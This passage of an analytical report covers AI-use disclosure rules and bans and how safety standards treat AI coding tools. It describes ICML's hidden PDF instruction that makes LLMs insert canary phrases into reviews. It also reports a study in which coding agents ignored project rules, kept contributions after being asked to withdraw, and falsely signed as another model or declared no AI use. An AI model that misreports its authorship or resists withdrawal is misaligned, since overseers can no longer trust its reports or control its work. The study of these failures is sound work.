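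Lower trust is less of a problem when the reader is an overseer. A client who trusts a designer 20% less may go elsewhere, but an assessor who trusts a statement less may check it more thoroughly, which is the purpose of a disclosure mandate. The danger is that the assessor then checks unlabelled code less. The students in Iannone's experiment shifted towards patches they wrongly believed were written by humans. An assessor with the same habit would be harder on firms that disclosed their AI use than on firms that hid it. To avoid this, the assessor would need to set a minimum level of checking for all code at a given integrity level and treat an AI label as a reason to add particular tests, not as a mark against the firm.

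### What a second disclosure would look like

Most of the experiments on AI disclosure recorded a single reaction to a stranger. The engineers whom reviewers marked down in the experiments at the Chinese company and Microsoft were fictional, so researchers couldn't observe whether the penalty would make real engineers hide their AI use the next time. By contrast, a pump maker and the FDA deal with each other for years. A reviewer might learn that one firm's statements are reliable and ask it fewer questions, or that AI labels don't predict faults and start to ignore them. Firms also learn, especially which phrases prompt follow-up questions.

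The coin-jar experiment had six rounds, and in the last three, participants learned the true value of each jar. This did not help the estimators, but Cain cautioned that they might have learned with many more rounds. In the house-price experiment, advisers still inflated their suggestions when pairs stayed together for four rounds. Those advisers risked only a few dollars and an anonymous estimator's goodwill, whereas a firm that misleads a regulator can lose an approval and face an inspection.

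The length of the relationship could also discourage honesty. Suppose a pump maker discloses that an AI agent drafted its dose check, and the review takes four months longer than usual. When the firm submits another pump the following year, it may be less willing to disclose AI use for fear of another delay.

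## Field data: AI-use disclosure rules and AI bans in practice

Since 2023, scientific journals, a large AI conference and hundreds of open-source software projects have adopted rules on AI use, and researchers have begun to measure how people behave under them. None of these overseers is a safety regulator, and an editor who misses an undisclosed use of AI risks embarrassment rather than a patient's injury. But the people under these rules have their own papers and code at stake, unlike the participants in most experiments, and they expect to deal with the same overseer again.

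### Journals that require authors to disclose AI use

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals and estimated AI use in 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 let authors use AI but required disclosure, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. One of those two, the Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions, explained that it did not ask about AI use because its editors could not screen for it consistently.

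It is hard to tell whether a model wrote a particular abstract, so the study estimated AI use for large groups of papers at once. Language models favour certain adjectives, and a group of abstracts that contains some AI-written text will use those adjectives more often than a purely human group would. The method treats the observed word frequencies as a mixture of a human pattern and an AI pattern:

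observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

It then finds the value of α, the AI share, that best fits all the adjectives. Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human abstracts, 11% of AI-written ones and 3% of the abstracts under study. Then α is 20%, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. Two other methods based on word counts gave very similar trends, while results from a commercial AI detector matched less closely. None of these methods can separate light polishing from wholesale drafting, and they may misclassify formulaic or non-native English as AI text.

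AI use rose steeply from 2023 in journals with and without an AI policy, and the growth rates did not differ significantly. This held within each discipline, and for both English-speaking and other countries. Disclosure mandates are not meant to reduce AI use, although the study's title presents this result as a failure. Of the journals that required disclosure, 96.8% expressly allowed AI for writing and editing. Only 27 journals banned AI, too few to analyse separately, so the study in effect compares disclosure rules with no rule.

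The count of actual disclosures is a better test. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 (0.1%) that disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025, but the estimated AI share was still about 40 times as high. The 0.43% represents no more than about 20 papers, because the sample contained only 4,513 from 2025.

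Two-thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. About 70% of all the journals had one, so if those journals published a proportionate share of the sampled papers, disclosure may have been no more common where journals asked for it. That would be stronger evidence against disclosure mandates than the growth in AI use is.

Unlike the drinking-water research, the study could not compare the same organisations before and after a rule applied to them. He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so some papers in the "policy" group may predate it. Journals without a policy were not a clean comparison group either, because the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors had already issued general guidance in 2023 that authors should declare AI use.

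Authors may have stayed silent because they did not know the rule, did not think it covered them, or feared that reviewers would judge them harshly. The study describes this silence as caution. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville who was not involved in the study, disagreed. In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, he compared it to hiding a conflict of interest and called it "a lie". He also blamed journals that exempt "light editing", which has no clear boundary. The data don't show which authors were confused and which were dishonest. An overseer would need to know, because a clearer question would help confused authors disclose, but only a better chance of detection would deter dishonest ones.

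### A question that every author has to answer

In April 2024, the medical publisher BMJ Group began requiring authors to state, when submitting a manuscript, whether they had used AI and, if so, how. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, reports that authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 (5.7%) of 25,114 submissions to 49 journals between April and November 2024.

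That is more than 50 times the overall rate in published papers and 13 times the rate for early 2025. The main reason is probably how the publisher asked. Authors who must answer a question about AI use before submitting can fail to disclose it only by lying or making a mistake, whereas authors who must remember a journal's guidelines and write their own statement can also forget. A few journals also collect the disclosure in a cover letter or the submission system, where a search of published papers would not find it.

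The BMJ figure also includes manuscripts that the journals later rejected and every kind of AI use, whereas He and Bu counted only help with writing. Of the authors who disclosed AI use to the BMJ journals, 87% had used it to improve their writing, but 87 authors had used it to generate data or other output, 44 to collect or analyse data, and 15 to write code. Nobody has tested the two ways of asking on similar authors, so the size of the effect is unknown.

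Even at BMJ Group, many authors who used AI probably did not disclose it. AlFayyad and colleagues cite surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their research, but comparing those figures with the disclosure rate exaggerates the gap, because the surveys measured use per researcher, not per paper. If 60% of researchers used AI, each on one paper in five, about 12% of papers would involve it, and a 5.7% disclosure rate would mean that roughly half of those papers disclosed it. The true share could be much lower, because manuscripts averaged between eight and nine authors, any of whom might have used AI.

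The number of authors also matters because the person who fills in the form may not know what the others did. Submissions that disclosed AI use had slightly fewer authors than the rest (8.39 against 8.90), which fits this explanation but also fits others. Similarly, a pump maker's regulatory affairs manager could honestly tick "no AI use" on an FDA form if the engineer had never mentioned the coding agent.

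### Open-source rules without a common format

Most open-source projects that have AI rules wrote them in 2026. Hora and colleagues classified 281 policies from popular projects and well-known software organisations. For code, 83.3% of the policies permit or encourage AI and 14.9% forbid it. Disclosure is compulsory in 48.8%, explicitly optional in 4.6%, and not mentioned in the rest. Two-thirds (67.3%) also expect a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and being able to explain the change. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that a slightly smaller share allowed AI (78%) and a similar share required disclosure (51%).

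Projects that want disclosure differ on where it should go and what it should include. Policies that name a place usually specify the description of the proposed change (65%) or the message recorded with the code (27%). Policies that specify the content most often require a description of how the contributor used AI (46%) or the name of the tool (33%), and only 7% of the requirements are for the model version.

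Because of these differences, an honest contributor can break a rule by accident. RustPython asks for a line that begins "Assisted-by" and forbids "Co-authored-by" lines. Apache Kafka accepts either. Requests, a Python library, tells contributors to delete any line that credits a model as co-author. Some coding agents add a "Co-authored-by" line by default, which breaks the rules of both RustPython and Requests.

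Projects also set different thresholds. Many policies apply only to "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful" AI use. Godot, a game engine, is more specific and presumes that changes of fewer than 15 lines are trivial. Line count would be a poor measure for safety-critical code, because the flaw in the pump's dose check could be in a single line. Kornia, a computer-vision library, asks contributors to choose between human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated, and says it will not punish anyone for confusing the last two. This removes a reason for contributors to stay silent when they are unsure which label applies.

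### How often contributors disclose

Few developers mention AI use when no rule requires it. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined more than 250,000 code repositories and found 1,292 explicit mentions of AI use, all in 156 of them.

Asking contributors about AI use seems to make them more likely to disclose it. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, searched for AI-use disclosures in changes proposed to 19 projects between January and September 2026. All eight mainstream scientific projects ask about AI use in the template that contributors fill in, but only three of the 11 quantum-computing projects do. In the median mainstream project, 4.56% of proposed changes disclosed AI use, compared with 0.43% in the median quantum project.

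The tenfold gap is weak evidence that the template had an effect, because the two groups had different contributors and the rates varied more within each group than between them. One person can also account for most of a project's disclosures. In one project, half of the code changes recorded in 2026 carried a disclosure, but a single maintainer had written 1,107 of the 1,145 disclosing changes in its history, so the high rate is not a sign of an honest team.

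Hora and colleagues describe a larger study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, who analysed 385 policies and found more disclosure and richer discussion between authors and reviewers in projects that had adopted a policy. This is only an association, since projects that bother to write a policy may already have had more conscientious contributors.

None of these studies shows how much AI the contributors used, so a disclosure rate of 4.56% might mean that nearly everyone who used AI disclosed it or that hardly anyone did. The second is more plausible. In a survey by Li and colleagues, 715 of 917 people in the quantum-software community (78%) said they used AI for quantum tasks, though those tasks included reading papers as well as writing code.

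Missing disclosures also take up maintainers' time. Maintainers in a 2026 quantum-software hackathon said they had to find out how contributors had used AI, even when the contribution was otherwise acceptable. Five of the ten maintainers who answered the survey said the event caused more work than they expected, compared with none of eight in 2023.

### The Linux kernel's tag

The Linux kernel runs in many embedded devices. Its developers ask contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line to any patch that an AI tool helped produce, and they have argued in public about whether this disclosure rule works. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, a developer had promised to put a rule in writing without committing to enforce it, and the written rule shipped with Linux 7.0.

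In July 2026 Corbet counted 706 changes with the line in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and asked the other developers how many patches they thought really involved AI. Corbet said the rule was widely ignored and that the kernel community should either enforce it seriously or drop it. Christian Brauner, another kernel developer, wanted to drop it because most people outside the core group did not disclose anyway.

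Others wanted to keep the disclosure line. In *Documentation*, a message in the same debate, Greg KH (2026) argued that reviewers need it because they evaluate AI-assisted patches differently. Greg KH did not care what the line said, and held contributors who lied about AI use responsible for the lie. Laurent Pinchart said that the information also affected a patch's priority, so an honest contributor may wait longer than one who hides AI use.

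The developers kept the rule but adopted the simpler label that Corbet had circulated, and the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* now specifies only "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet had recalled that recording the model's name would let developers find every patch a model had touched if a court ruled against it in a copyright case or if it turned out to be prone to a particular security flaw. He could not guess whether this would ever prove useful.

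The kernel, BMJ Group and the mainstream scientific projects all have disclosure rates close to 5%. This is probably a coincidence, because they count different things, and the kernel's rate is too low to the extent that some maintainers remove the disclosure line before applying a patch. In all three, most people who used AI could stay silent with little risk of being found out.

### A ban that the overseer could check

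The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest AI conferences, tested a ban more rigorously than any journal or software project has. Reviewers for its 2026 conference worked under either Policy A, which banned language models, or Policy B, which allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and its related work and to polish a review. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either, so nobody who strongly preferred to use AI had to give it up (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

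For each paper, the organisers then drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF for language models to include both in their reviews. If a reviewer gave the file to a model and pasted the answer into the review form, the two phrases would usually appear. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. A person also checked every suspicious review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly accusing even one Policy A reviewer at 0.0001.

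ICML found 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers that broke the rule. It deleted the reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had failed the test. Many reviewers were also authors whom the conference had designated to review in return for consideration of their own submission. If a designated reviewer had broken the rule, ICML rejected that submission.

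The first version of the announcement linked 497 rejected papers to all 506 reviewers. A correction on 26 March explained that 398 of them were designated reviewers for the 497 papers, some for more than one. The other 108 were not designated reviewers for any active submission, so none of the rejections were tied to them.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but this understates the breach rate because the total includes reviewers who were allowed to use AI. If half of the reviews came under Policy A, the rate among them would be about 2%. The hidden instruction also missed many breaches. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time, so it could miss even a reviewer who pasted a model's answer unchanged. It would probably also have missed reviewers who rewrote the answer, removed the hidden text or asked a model about a passage without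 uploading the file. If only a quarter of rule-breakers pasted an answer unchanged and the instruction worked 80% of the time, the test would have caught one breach in five, and the true number would be nearly 4,000.

The penalty was high enough to deter most people who understood the risk. If a reviewer's own paper was worth 200 hours of work and AI saved four hours on a review, a 2% chance of detection would make cheating not worthwhile under the earlier model. The actual chance was around 80% for a reviewer who copied a model's answer. The hidden instruction had also been public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The people ICML caught must have been unaware of the test or careless about it, which suggests that a ban's deterrent effect depends on how likely people think they are to be caught, whatever the actual probability.

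Enforcement also hurt people who had not broken the rule. The rejected papers may have had co-authors who had followed it, and some papers that lost a review needed a new reviewer. ICML did not claim that the deleted reviews were bad. A safety overseer would face the same problem if it rejected a sound dose check because an engineer had used AI to write it despite a ban.

### Bans inside software organisations

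In a field closer to the pump maker's, the software-security company Black Duck surveyed 785 embedded-software professionals in 2025. Among organisations that prohibited AI coding assistants, 75% said developers used them anyway.

Black Duck sells tools that check code for security flaws, so it benefits when managers worry about hidden AI code. The survey question measures what respondents know or suspect about their colleagues, and a respondent could answer yes after hearing of a single case. In a firm of 50 developers who each have a 97% chance of obeying a ban, the chance that at least one breaks it is about 78%, so even a ban that stopped nearly all AI use could produce a figure like Black Duck's. The survey is good evidence that some developers use AI despite bans, but it doesn't show how much AI use the bans prevent.

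It suggests that many of these organisations know about breaches and have not stopped them. If one of them told a client that it used no AI, it would be describing its policy, but the client might think it was describing the code.

Some open-source projects respond to unwanted AI work without trying to detect it. The share of security reports to curl, a data transfer tool, that were valid fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, which its maintainer blamed on AI-generated reports and weaker human ones. Li and colleagues describe how the project then stopped paying for reports in January 2026. In the earlier model, ending payments lowers b, the gain from using AI, instead of raising the detection probability or the penalty. A pump maker could similarly drop productivity targets for its highest-integrity code, so that engineers would have less reason to break a ban.

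### When the AI agent does not read the rule

Many contributors now leave most of the work to a coding agent, which may never see the project's rules. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents real problems to fix in copies of 49 open-source projects with AI rules. The agents ran on GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each had to change the code and describe the change in writing, as if submitting it to the project, and the researchers checked whether it followed the relevant rule. They repeated the test with the rule quoted in a file the agent loads automatically, and also gave agents that broke a rule one chance to correct the work. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents.

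| Rule | No help | Rule quoted | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not contribute AI-made changes | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose AI use | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |

Without help, the agents opened the file containing the rule in only 12 of 347 runs. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents readily add a step to their work but resist undoing that work. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, kept its contribution in all 30 cases where a message said the project banned AI work and asked it to withdraw. The results for ICML's hidden instruction fit this pattern, since adding two phrases to a review is also an extra step.

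Each cell represents about 30 runs or fewer, and later models may behave differently. The agents also received only a request for a fix, whereas a careful engineer would tell the agent about a ban or not use an agent at all. But the experiment shows how someone could break a ban unintentionally, for example by leaving an agent connected to a project's list of open problems. A pump maker that banned AI from the dose check would need to block the agent's access to that code, because a sentence in the coding guidelines would achieve little.

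Some of the disclosures were also false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude, a competitor's model, and some agents ticked a box stating that nobody had used AI. An overseer who counted disclosures would treat the wrong signatures as compliance. The software that runs the agent already has the model's name, so it could add the correct signature itself.

### The two kinds of rule on the same questions

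Disclosure mandates and bans look quite different when compared on the same three points.

| Rule | Did AI use change? | Were people honest? | Did the overseer enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal disclosure policies | No detectable effect on growth | Very few disclosed, though the rate was rising | No sanctions in the data |
| BMJ Group's question | Not measured | 5.7% of submissions disclosed, probably well below true use | No sanctions in the data |
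| Linux kernel tag | Not measured | About 5% of changes carry it | Little sign of it |
| ICML's no-AI policy | Not measured | At least 506 reviewers broke their promise | Yes, with 497 rejected papers |
| Employers' bans on coding assistants | Not measured | 75% of organisations know of breaches | Unknown |

No study measured whether a ban reduced AI use, which is the main reason to have one. ICML may be able to, because it put hidden instructions in every paper. It could compare how often the phrases from those instructions appear in reviews under Policy A and Policy B. The comparison would be imperfect because reviewers had a say in their own policy, but it would give the first estimate of how much AI use a checked ban prevents.

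The honesty figures are hard to compare because under a mandate researchers count the people who admitted using AI, while under a ban they count the people who got caught. A low count suggests poor compliance with a mandate but could mean good compliance with a ban. Even a weak mandate helps an overseer direct inspections by identifying some AI-assisted work, whereas a ban identifies none until a check succeeds. However, the work disclosed under a mandate will be biased towards that of honest people.

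Only ICML clearly enforced its rule at scale, and it had advantages that most overseers lack. It controlled the documents that rule-breakers fed to a model, held something that most of them valued, and had their explicit agreement to the rule. FDA controls the approval that a pump maker wants, but the firm writes its own requirements and code, so the agency has no document in which to hide a test for AI use. The firm could hide one in the requirements it gives its engineers for each function.

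Software projects often threaten penalties for low-quality AI work, but there is little data on how often they apply them. Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures against such work in projects' policies, including 91 threats to close the contribution and 39 to ban the contributor. They leave the question of whether anyone follows the policies to future work. Deno, a tool for running JavaScript programs, says it will reject contributions on suspicion of undisclosed AI use. This rule is easy to apply, but it can punish people who wrote the code themselves.

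A firm may find it easier to copy ICML's choice of policies than its hidden instructions. A pump maker could ask which engineers prefer to work without AI and have them write the tests for its most critical functions, such as the dose check, while colleagues use a coding agent to write the code. The ban would then cover only people who had accepted it, and the test writers would never have seen the agent's draft.

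## Critical software: what the standards require when AI writes or checks code

Unlike the journals, conferences and software projects in the last section, the main safety standards for software mostly neither ask people whether they used AI nor tell them not to. Their committees finished them before coding agents existed, so a developer has to treat an agent like any other tool, such as a compiler. The developer works out what harm an error in the tool's output could do and whether a later step would catch it. The tool needs little scrutiny if a later step would catch the error. Otherwise, the developer has to show that the tool deserves trust, a process called tool qualification. Pump makers follow their own medical standards, but the same reasoning applies to the dose check.

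### Aviation: verify the output or qualify the tool

Most new aircraft software follows DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. Developers have to meet more objectives at higher levels, such as showing that the source code matches detailed requirements.

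A developer has to qualify a tool only if it replaces, shortens or automates work that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. Under the previous version of the standard, the FAA required qualification only if the tool could put an error into the aircraft's software or miss an existing one, its output would not be verified, and the developer relied on it to meet or replace one of the standard's objectives (Kornecki, 2007, *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*).

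An AI agent that drafts a flight-control function could introduce an error, but the agent needs no qualification if engineers check the code as DO-178C prescribes for any source code. The developer must give the certifier the same evidence as if a person had written it.

When a tool needs qualification, a companion standard, DO-330, sets out the work required at each of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), gives the level for each use of a tool.

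| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and the developer drops other work because of the result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software, and the developer drops only the check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At the strictest level of tool qualification, the testing approaches what level A software itself requires, according to Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools. A firm that wanted to use a commercial language model without verifying its output would struggle to supply the evidence. Kornecki said that vendors of ordinary code generators rarely disclosed their translation algorithms, which they regarded as intellectual property, and that a tool's qualification applied only to one specific aircraft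 system. The older standard, DO-178B, also limited qualification to deterministic tools, which produce the same output from the same input in the same environment. A frozen copy of a language model with the randomness switched off might meet this definition, since it concerns only the output and not how the tool produces it, but a cloud model that its vendor updates every few weeks would not.

Charrier considers AI results too approximate to fit the qualification process. In a June 2026 talk at a workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, Charrier also raised questions a certifier would want answered, such as how the developer trained the model and whether anyone can estimate how many faults it will miss.

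For now, a firm has to verify what the agent writes. Makers of aircraft software already did this with conventional code generators. Kornecki noted that because they had to verify the result of every step anyway, they gained little by also qualifying the tool, and many used unqualified tools successfully.

This route has a drawback. Pothon (2015) explains in *Dissimilar tools* that a firm with a qualified code generator can claim credit for some of the required testing, while a firm with an unqualified one has to run every test, however carefully it verifies the output. An AI agent can therefore save an aircraft developer time on writing code but not on testing it. In the earlier model's terms, the standard makes b, the gain from using AI, much smaller than for an ordinary website.

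The same logic applies to AI that checks code. An AI reviewer that runs in addition to all the required human reviews needs no qualification, because the developer doesn't rely on it to meet any requirement. If engineers stopped reading the functions that the AI had passed, the AI would be doing required work unverified, and the developer would need to qualify it at TQL-5. If the developer also dropped some tests because the AI had passed the code, the AI would need TQL-4 for software at levels A and B.

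Pothon also describes a way to verify one code generator with another. An unqualified generator produces the code that will run on the aircraft. A second generator, developed independently, produces its own version from the same design, and a checker compares the two. The second generator and the checker need only TQL-5, even at level A, where a generator used alone without verification of its output would need TQL-1. This was Pothon's personal view, and a forum of aviation software specialists had discussed the topic without reaching a consensus.

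Using two generators works only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. They need separate development teams or different technical approaches, and they can't share code libraries. Even writing both in the same scripting language could be a problem, because they would share an interpreter. Running one language model twice would not meet this condition. Two models from different vendors would be better, but both were probably trained on much of the same public code, so the firm would still have to show that their mistakes differ.

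### Cars: one agent, two classifications

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, leads to a similar result through an explicit classification. A developer first rates the tool's impact as TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part of the vehicle nor let one go undetected, and as TI2 otherwise. The developer then rates confidence that the process will prevent or catch the tool's errors, which the standard calls tool error detection. High confidence is TD1, medium is TD2 and anything lower is TD3.

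Together these give the tool confidence level, or TCL. A TI1 tool is always TCL1. For a TI2 tool, TD1 gives TCL1, TD2 gives TCL2 and TD3 gives TCL3. The name is misleading, because a high level means the developer depends heavily on the tool. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. To qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool, the developer can point to successful past use, evaluate how the vendor developed the tool, validate the tool or show that the vendor built it to a safety standard. At ASIL D, the highest integrity level, the standard favours validation and development to a safety standard.

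Suppose a coding agent drafts a braking routine at ASIL D.

| | Full independent checking | Little independent checking |
|---|---|---|
| Work after the draft | One engineer reviews every line, another writes tests from the requirement, and conventional tools analyse the code | The agent writes the tests and one engineer skims the result |
| Tool impact | TI2 | TI2 |
| Error detection | TD1 | TD3 |
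| Confidence level | TCL1 | TCL3 |
| Consequence | No qualification | The firm must qualify the agent for ASIL D |

The model, the prompt and the code could be identical in both columns. A firm in the right-hand column would have to validate a general-purpose language model for writing brake code, or show that its vendor built it to a safety standard, which no commercial vendor is likely to have done. In practice, ISO 26262 therefore allows the firm to use the agent if it does the checks.

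The weak point is that ISO 26262 sets no number for "confidence", and the firm makes the first judgement about its own process. As with New York's hiring law, the firm has a reason to reach the convenient answer, here TD1, because any other rating brings expensive work. An assessor who doubted the choice could plant a few faults in the agent's drafts and count how many the firm's process caught.

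In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, written for the same June workshop, NVIDIA engineers Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) classified a real tool, an AI reviewer for the written software requirements of DriveOS, the company's operating system for cars. The tool reports possible defects and can't edit the requirements. They divided its work into eight phases and analysed how an error in each could reach the user. Five phases are deterministic, two are mixed and one relies mainly on a language model. A false alarm wastes an engineer's time or leads to a wrong change. A missed defect may surface late in development, when it costs more to fix and could affect safety, so they tuned the tool to raise too many alarms rather than too few.

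They classify the tool as TI2, because it could mask an error, and as TD1, because of safeguards in the tool, rules for using it and later development steps. They expect an assessment of TCL1. The tool's findings can then support the argument that the requirements are adequate but can never be the only evidence for it. NVIDIA also plans to introduce AI reviewers before AI generators, so that a tested review process is in place before any model writes requirements.

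This is a careful design, but two parts of its justification are in tension. According to the slides, firms need automation because checking tens of millions of possible pairs of documents by hand would take tens of thousands of engineer-days. Yet confidence in TD1 rests partly on people and later activities catching what the tool misses. If people can't check everything, they will rely on the tool to tell them where to look, and they may check what it has passed less carefully. Di Miscio and Saracino list this complacency among the risks. Whether TD1 holds depends on how engineers behave after a year of using the tool, which can't be known when the tool is classified at the start of the project.

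*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes that AI tools design the software, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews. Conventional checks such as static analysis and code coverage would validate the results, leaving only a few steps for people. Slotosch describes the proposal as mainly theoretical and not based on practical experience. It shows how far a firm might go while still claiming to follow ISO 26262.

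### The line in IEC 61508 that engineers misread

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for electronic systems, and several industries have derived their own standards from it. Engineers often cite a line in Part 3, which covers software, as an argument against AI. The line appears in the 2010 edition, which is still current, in a table of techniques for designing the architecture of safety software. The table makes no recommendation on "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

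The line covers software that uses AI to correct faults while the safety system is running. The techniques around it in the table, including fault detection, graceful degradation and dynamic reconfiguration, are all features of the finished system. Compilers, code generators and test tools fall under separate requirements for support tools, also in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). The table for those requirements covers matters such as the choice of programming language, certified tools and confidence gained from earlier use, but has no entry for AI.

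Even for running systems, the restriction is weaker than a ban. Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that a developer who uses a "not recommended" technique should justify it.

Lundteigen and others nonetheless read the line on fault correction broadly. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises it as a recommendation against AI above SIL 1. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, partly because training data take the place of an explicit specification and nobody can review a trained model as they would review ordinary code. These are good reasons to keep a neural network out of an emergency shutdown system, but they don't apply to ordinary code that a model drafted and an engineer can read. A table in the same course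 text breaks down a requirement to shut down a reactor at high pressure into design details, and its caption credits Microsoft's Copilot with assistance. The line on fault correction does not apply to that kind of help.

This misreading can do harm. A firm that wrongly believes the standard forbids AI tools at SIL 2 may tell its assessor that it uses none, while its engineers use them anyway, as the embedded-software survey suggests many do. An assessor who shares the belief might reject sound work.

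CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, an April 2026 draft amendment to the European standard for rail software, aims to address "misunderstandings" about AI. The standard's table of architecture techniques has a restrictive entry for AI and machine learning. The draft explains that this table is for functions that run in the finished system and does not directly apply to support tools or the production of source code. It also covers generative AI by name, with examples such as writing code from a specification or test cases from requirements.

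The amendment adds no technical requirements, but its advice on cloud tools is useful to an overseer. Under that advice, firms should consider recording the versions of any evolving models and data sets a tool relies on, and keeping local copies in case the vendor withdraws the tool. Members could comment until 26 June 2026, and CENELEC plans to publish the amendment in April 2027.

### Where AI tools fit in ISO/IEC TR 5469

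ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, is the closest thing to an international text on the subject. It notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

The full text, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), classifies AI by how people use it and by how well existing methods can deal with it. AI used only during development falls into usage level B1 if the resulting function can make automated decisions, and B2 if it can't. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards, while Class II technology needs additional methods. For Class III, the working group knew of no methods that would reduce the risk enough.

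It is unclear which class a coding agent belongs to. A firm that classifies the language model would naturally choose Class III, because nobody can review the model's billions of parameters against a safety standard. If the firm instead classifies the C code that the model wrote, Class I fits, because engineers can review and test that code as usual. TR 5469 gives some support to the second reading. It allows developers to apply the existing standards to what a machine-learning system has learned, once people have analysed it and turned it into validated engineering knowledge.

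Firms do not have to follow the report. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that a technical report contains no requirements, although courts and other organisations may treat it as a guide to good practice. Ladkin also argues that the report's description of an AI system does not fit the adaptive flight controls that NASA tested, which suggests that its categories need revision even for AI inside a product.

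The standards are slow to change. Lundteigen writes that work is under way to turn TR 5469 into a formal standard, and according to TR 5469, the fault-correction line is under review for future editions of IEC 61508. DO-178C and DO-330 both date from 2011, while coding agents improve several times a year.

### What a certification plan already reveals

None of these standards specifically requires a firm to declare its use of AI. EASA's guidance does not mention AI, and its American counterpart, the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, is based on the same 2011 standards. The rail draft recommends keeping records but does not require a declaration.

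Firms do have to declare tools, however. An aircraft developer submits a plan at the start of certification, covering any tool that needs qualification, and a summary at the end. It must also give EASA any other required record on request, and under DO-178C these include an index of the tools in the development environment. If the developer later changes approved software, the analysis of the change should cover new tool versions and new uses of existing tools. Such an analysis would cover the change at the pump maker in the earlier example, whose agent wrote only comments when the project began but drafted the dose check six months later. ISO 26262 requires a car supplier to plan its use of each tool, including the version, configuration, tasks and highest integrity level.

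A coding agent fits easily into such a list. Disclosing it this way avoids having to define "substantial" AI use, because the question is the same for every tool. It also carries less stigma, since the agent appears beside a compiler and a test framework. An assessor can partly check the answer by comparing the list with the software installed on the engineers' machines.

The list of AI tools has gaps. An engineer who pastes a requirement into a chatbot on a phone and types in the answer leaves no trace on the firm's systems. Firms may also leave out an agent because they think of it as autocomplete. Even a complete list would show only that an agent was available, but an assessor needs to know which functions it wrote and whether it also wrote their tests. A certifier could get much of this information without a new standard by asking every applicant to state which requirements, code, tests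 and reviews each AI tool on the list contributed to.

### When the code and the tests share a mistake

That information matters because every way of complying with these standards relies on independent checks. DO-178C does not require a tool to be qualified if people verify its output, and ISO 26262 assigns TD1, its highest level of confidence in error detection, if the process would catch the tool's error. Neither conclusion holds if the check repeats the mistake it is supposed to find.

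Suppose an agent misunderstands two requirements in every 100. If a person writes the tests from the same requirements and repeats the agent's misunderstanding one time in ten, 0.2 faults per 100 requirements go undetected. If the agent also writes the tests and repeats its own misunderstanding eight times in ten, 1.6 go undetected. These figures are invented, and the real ones will vary by model and task. But adding more tests hardly changes the result, because the code will pass every test based on the same misunderstanding.

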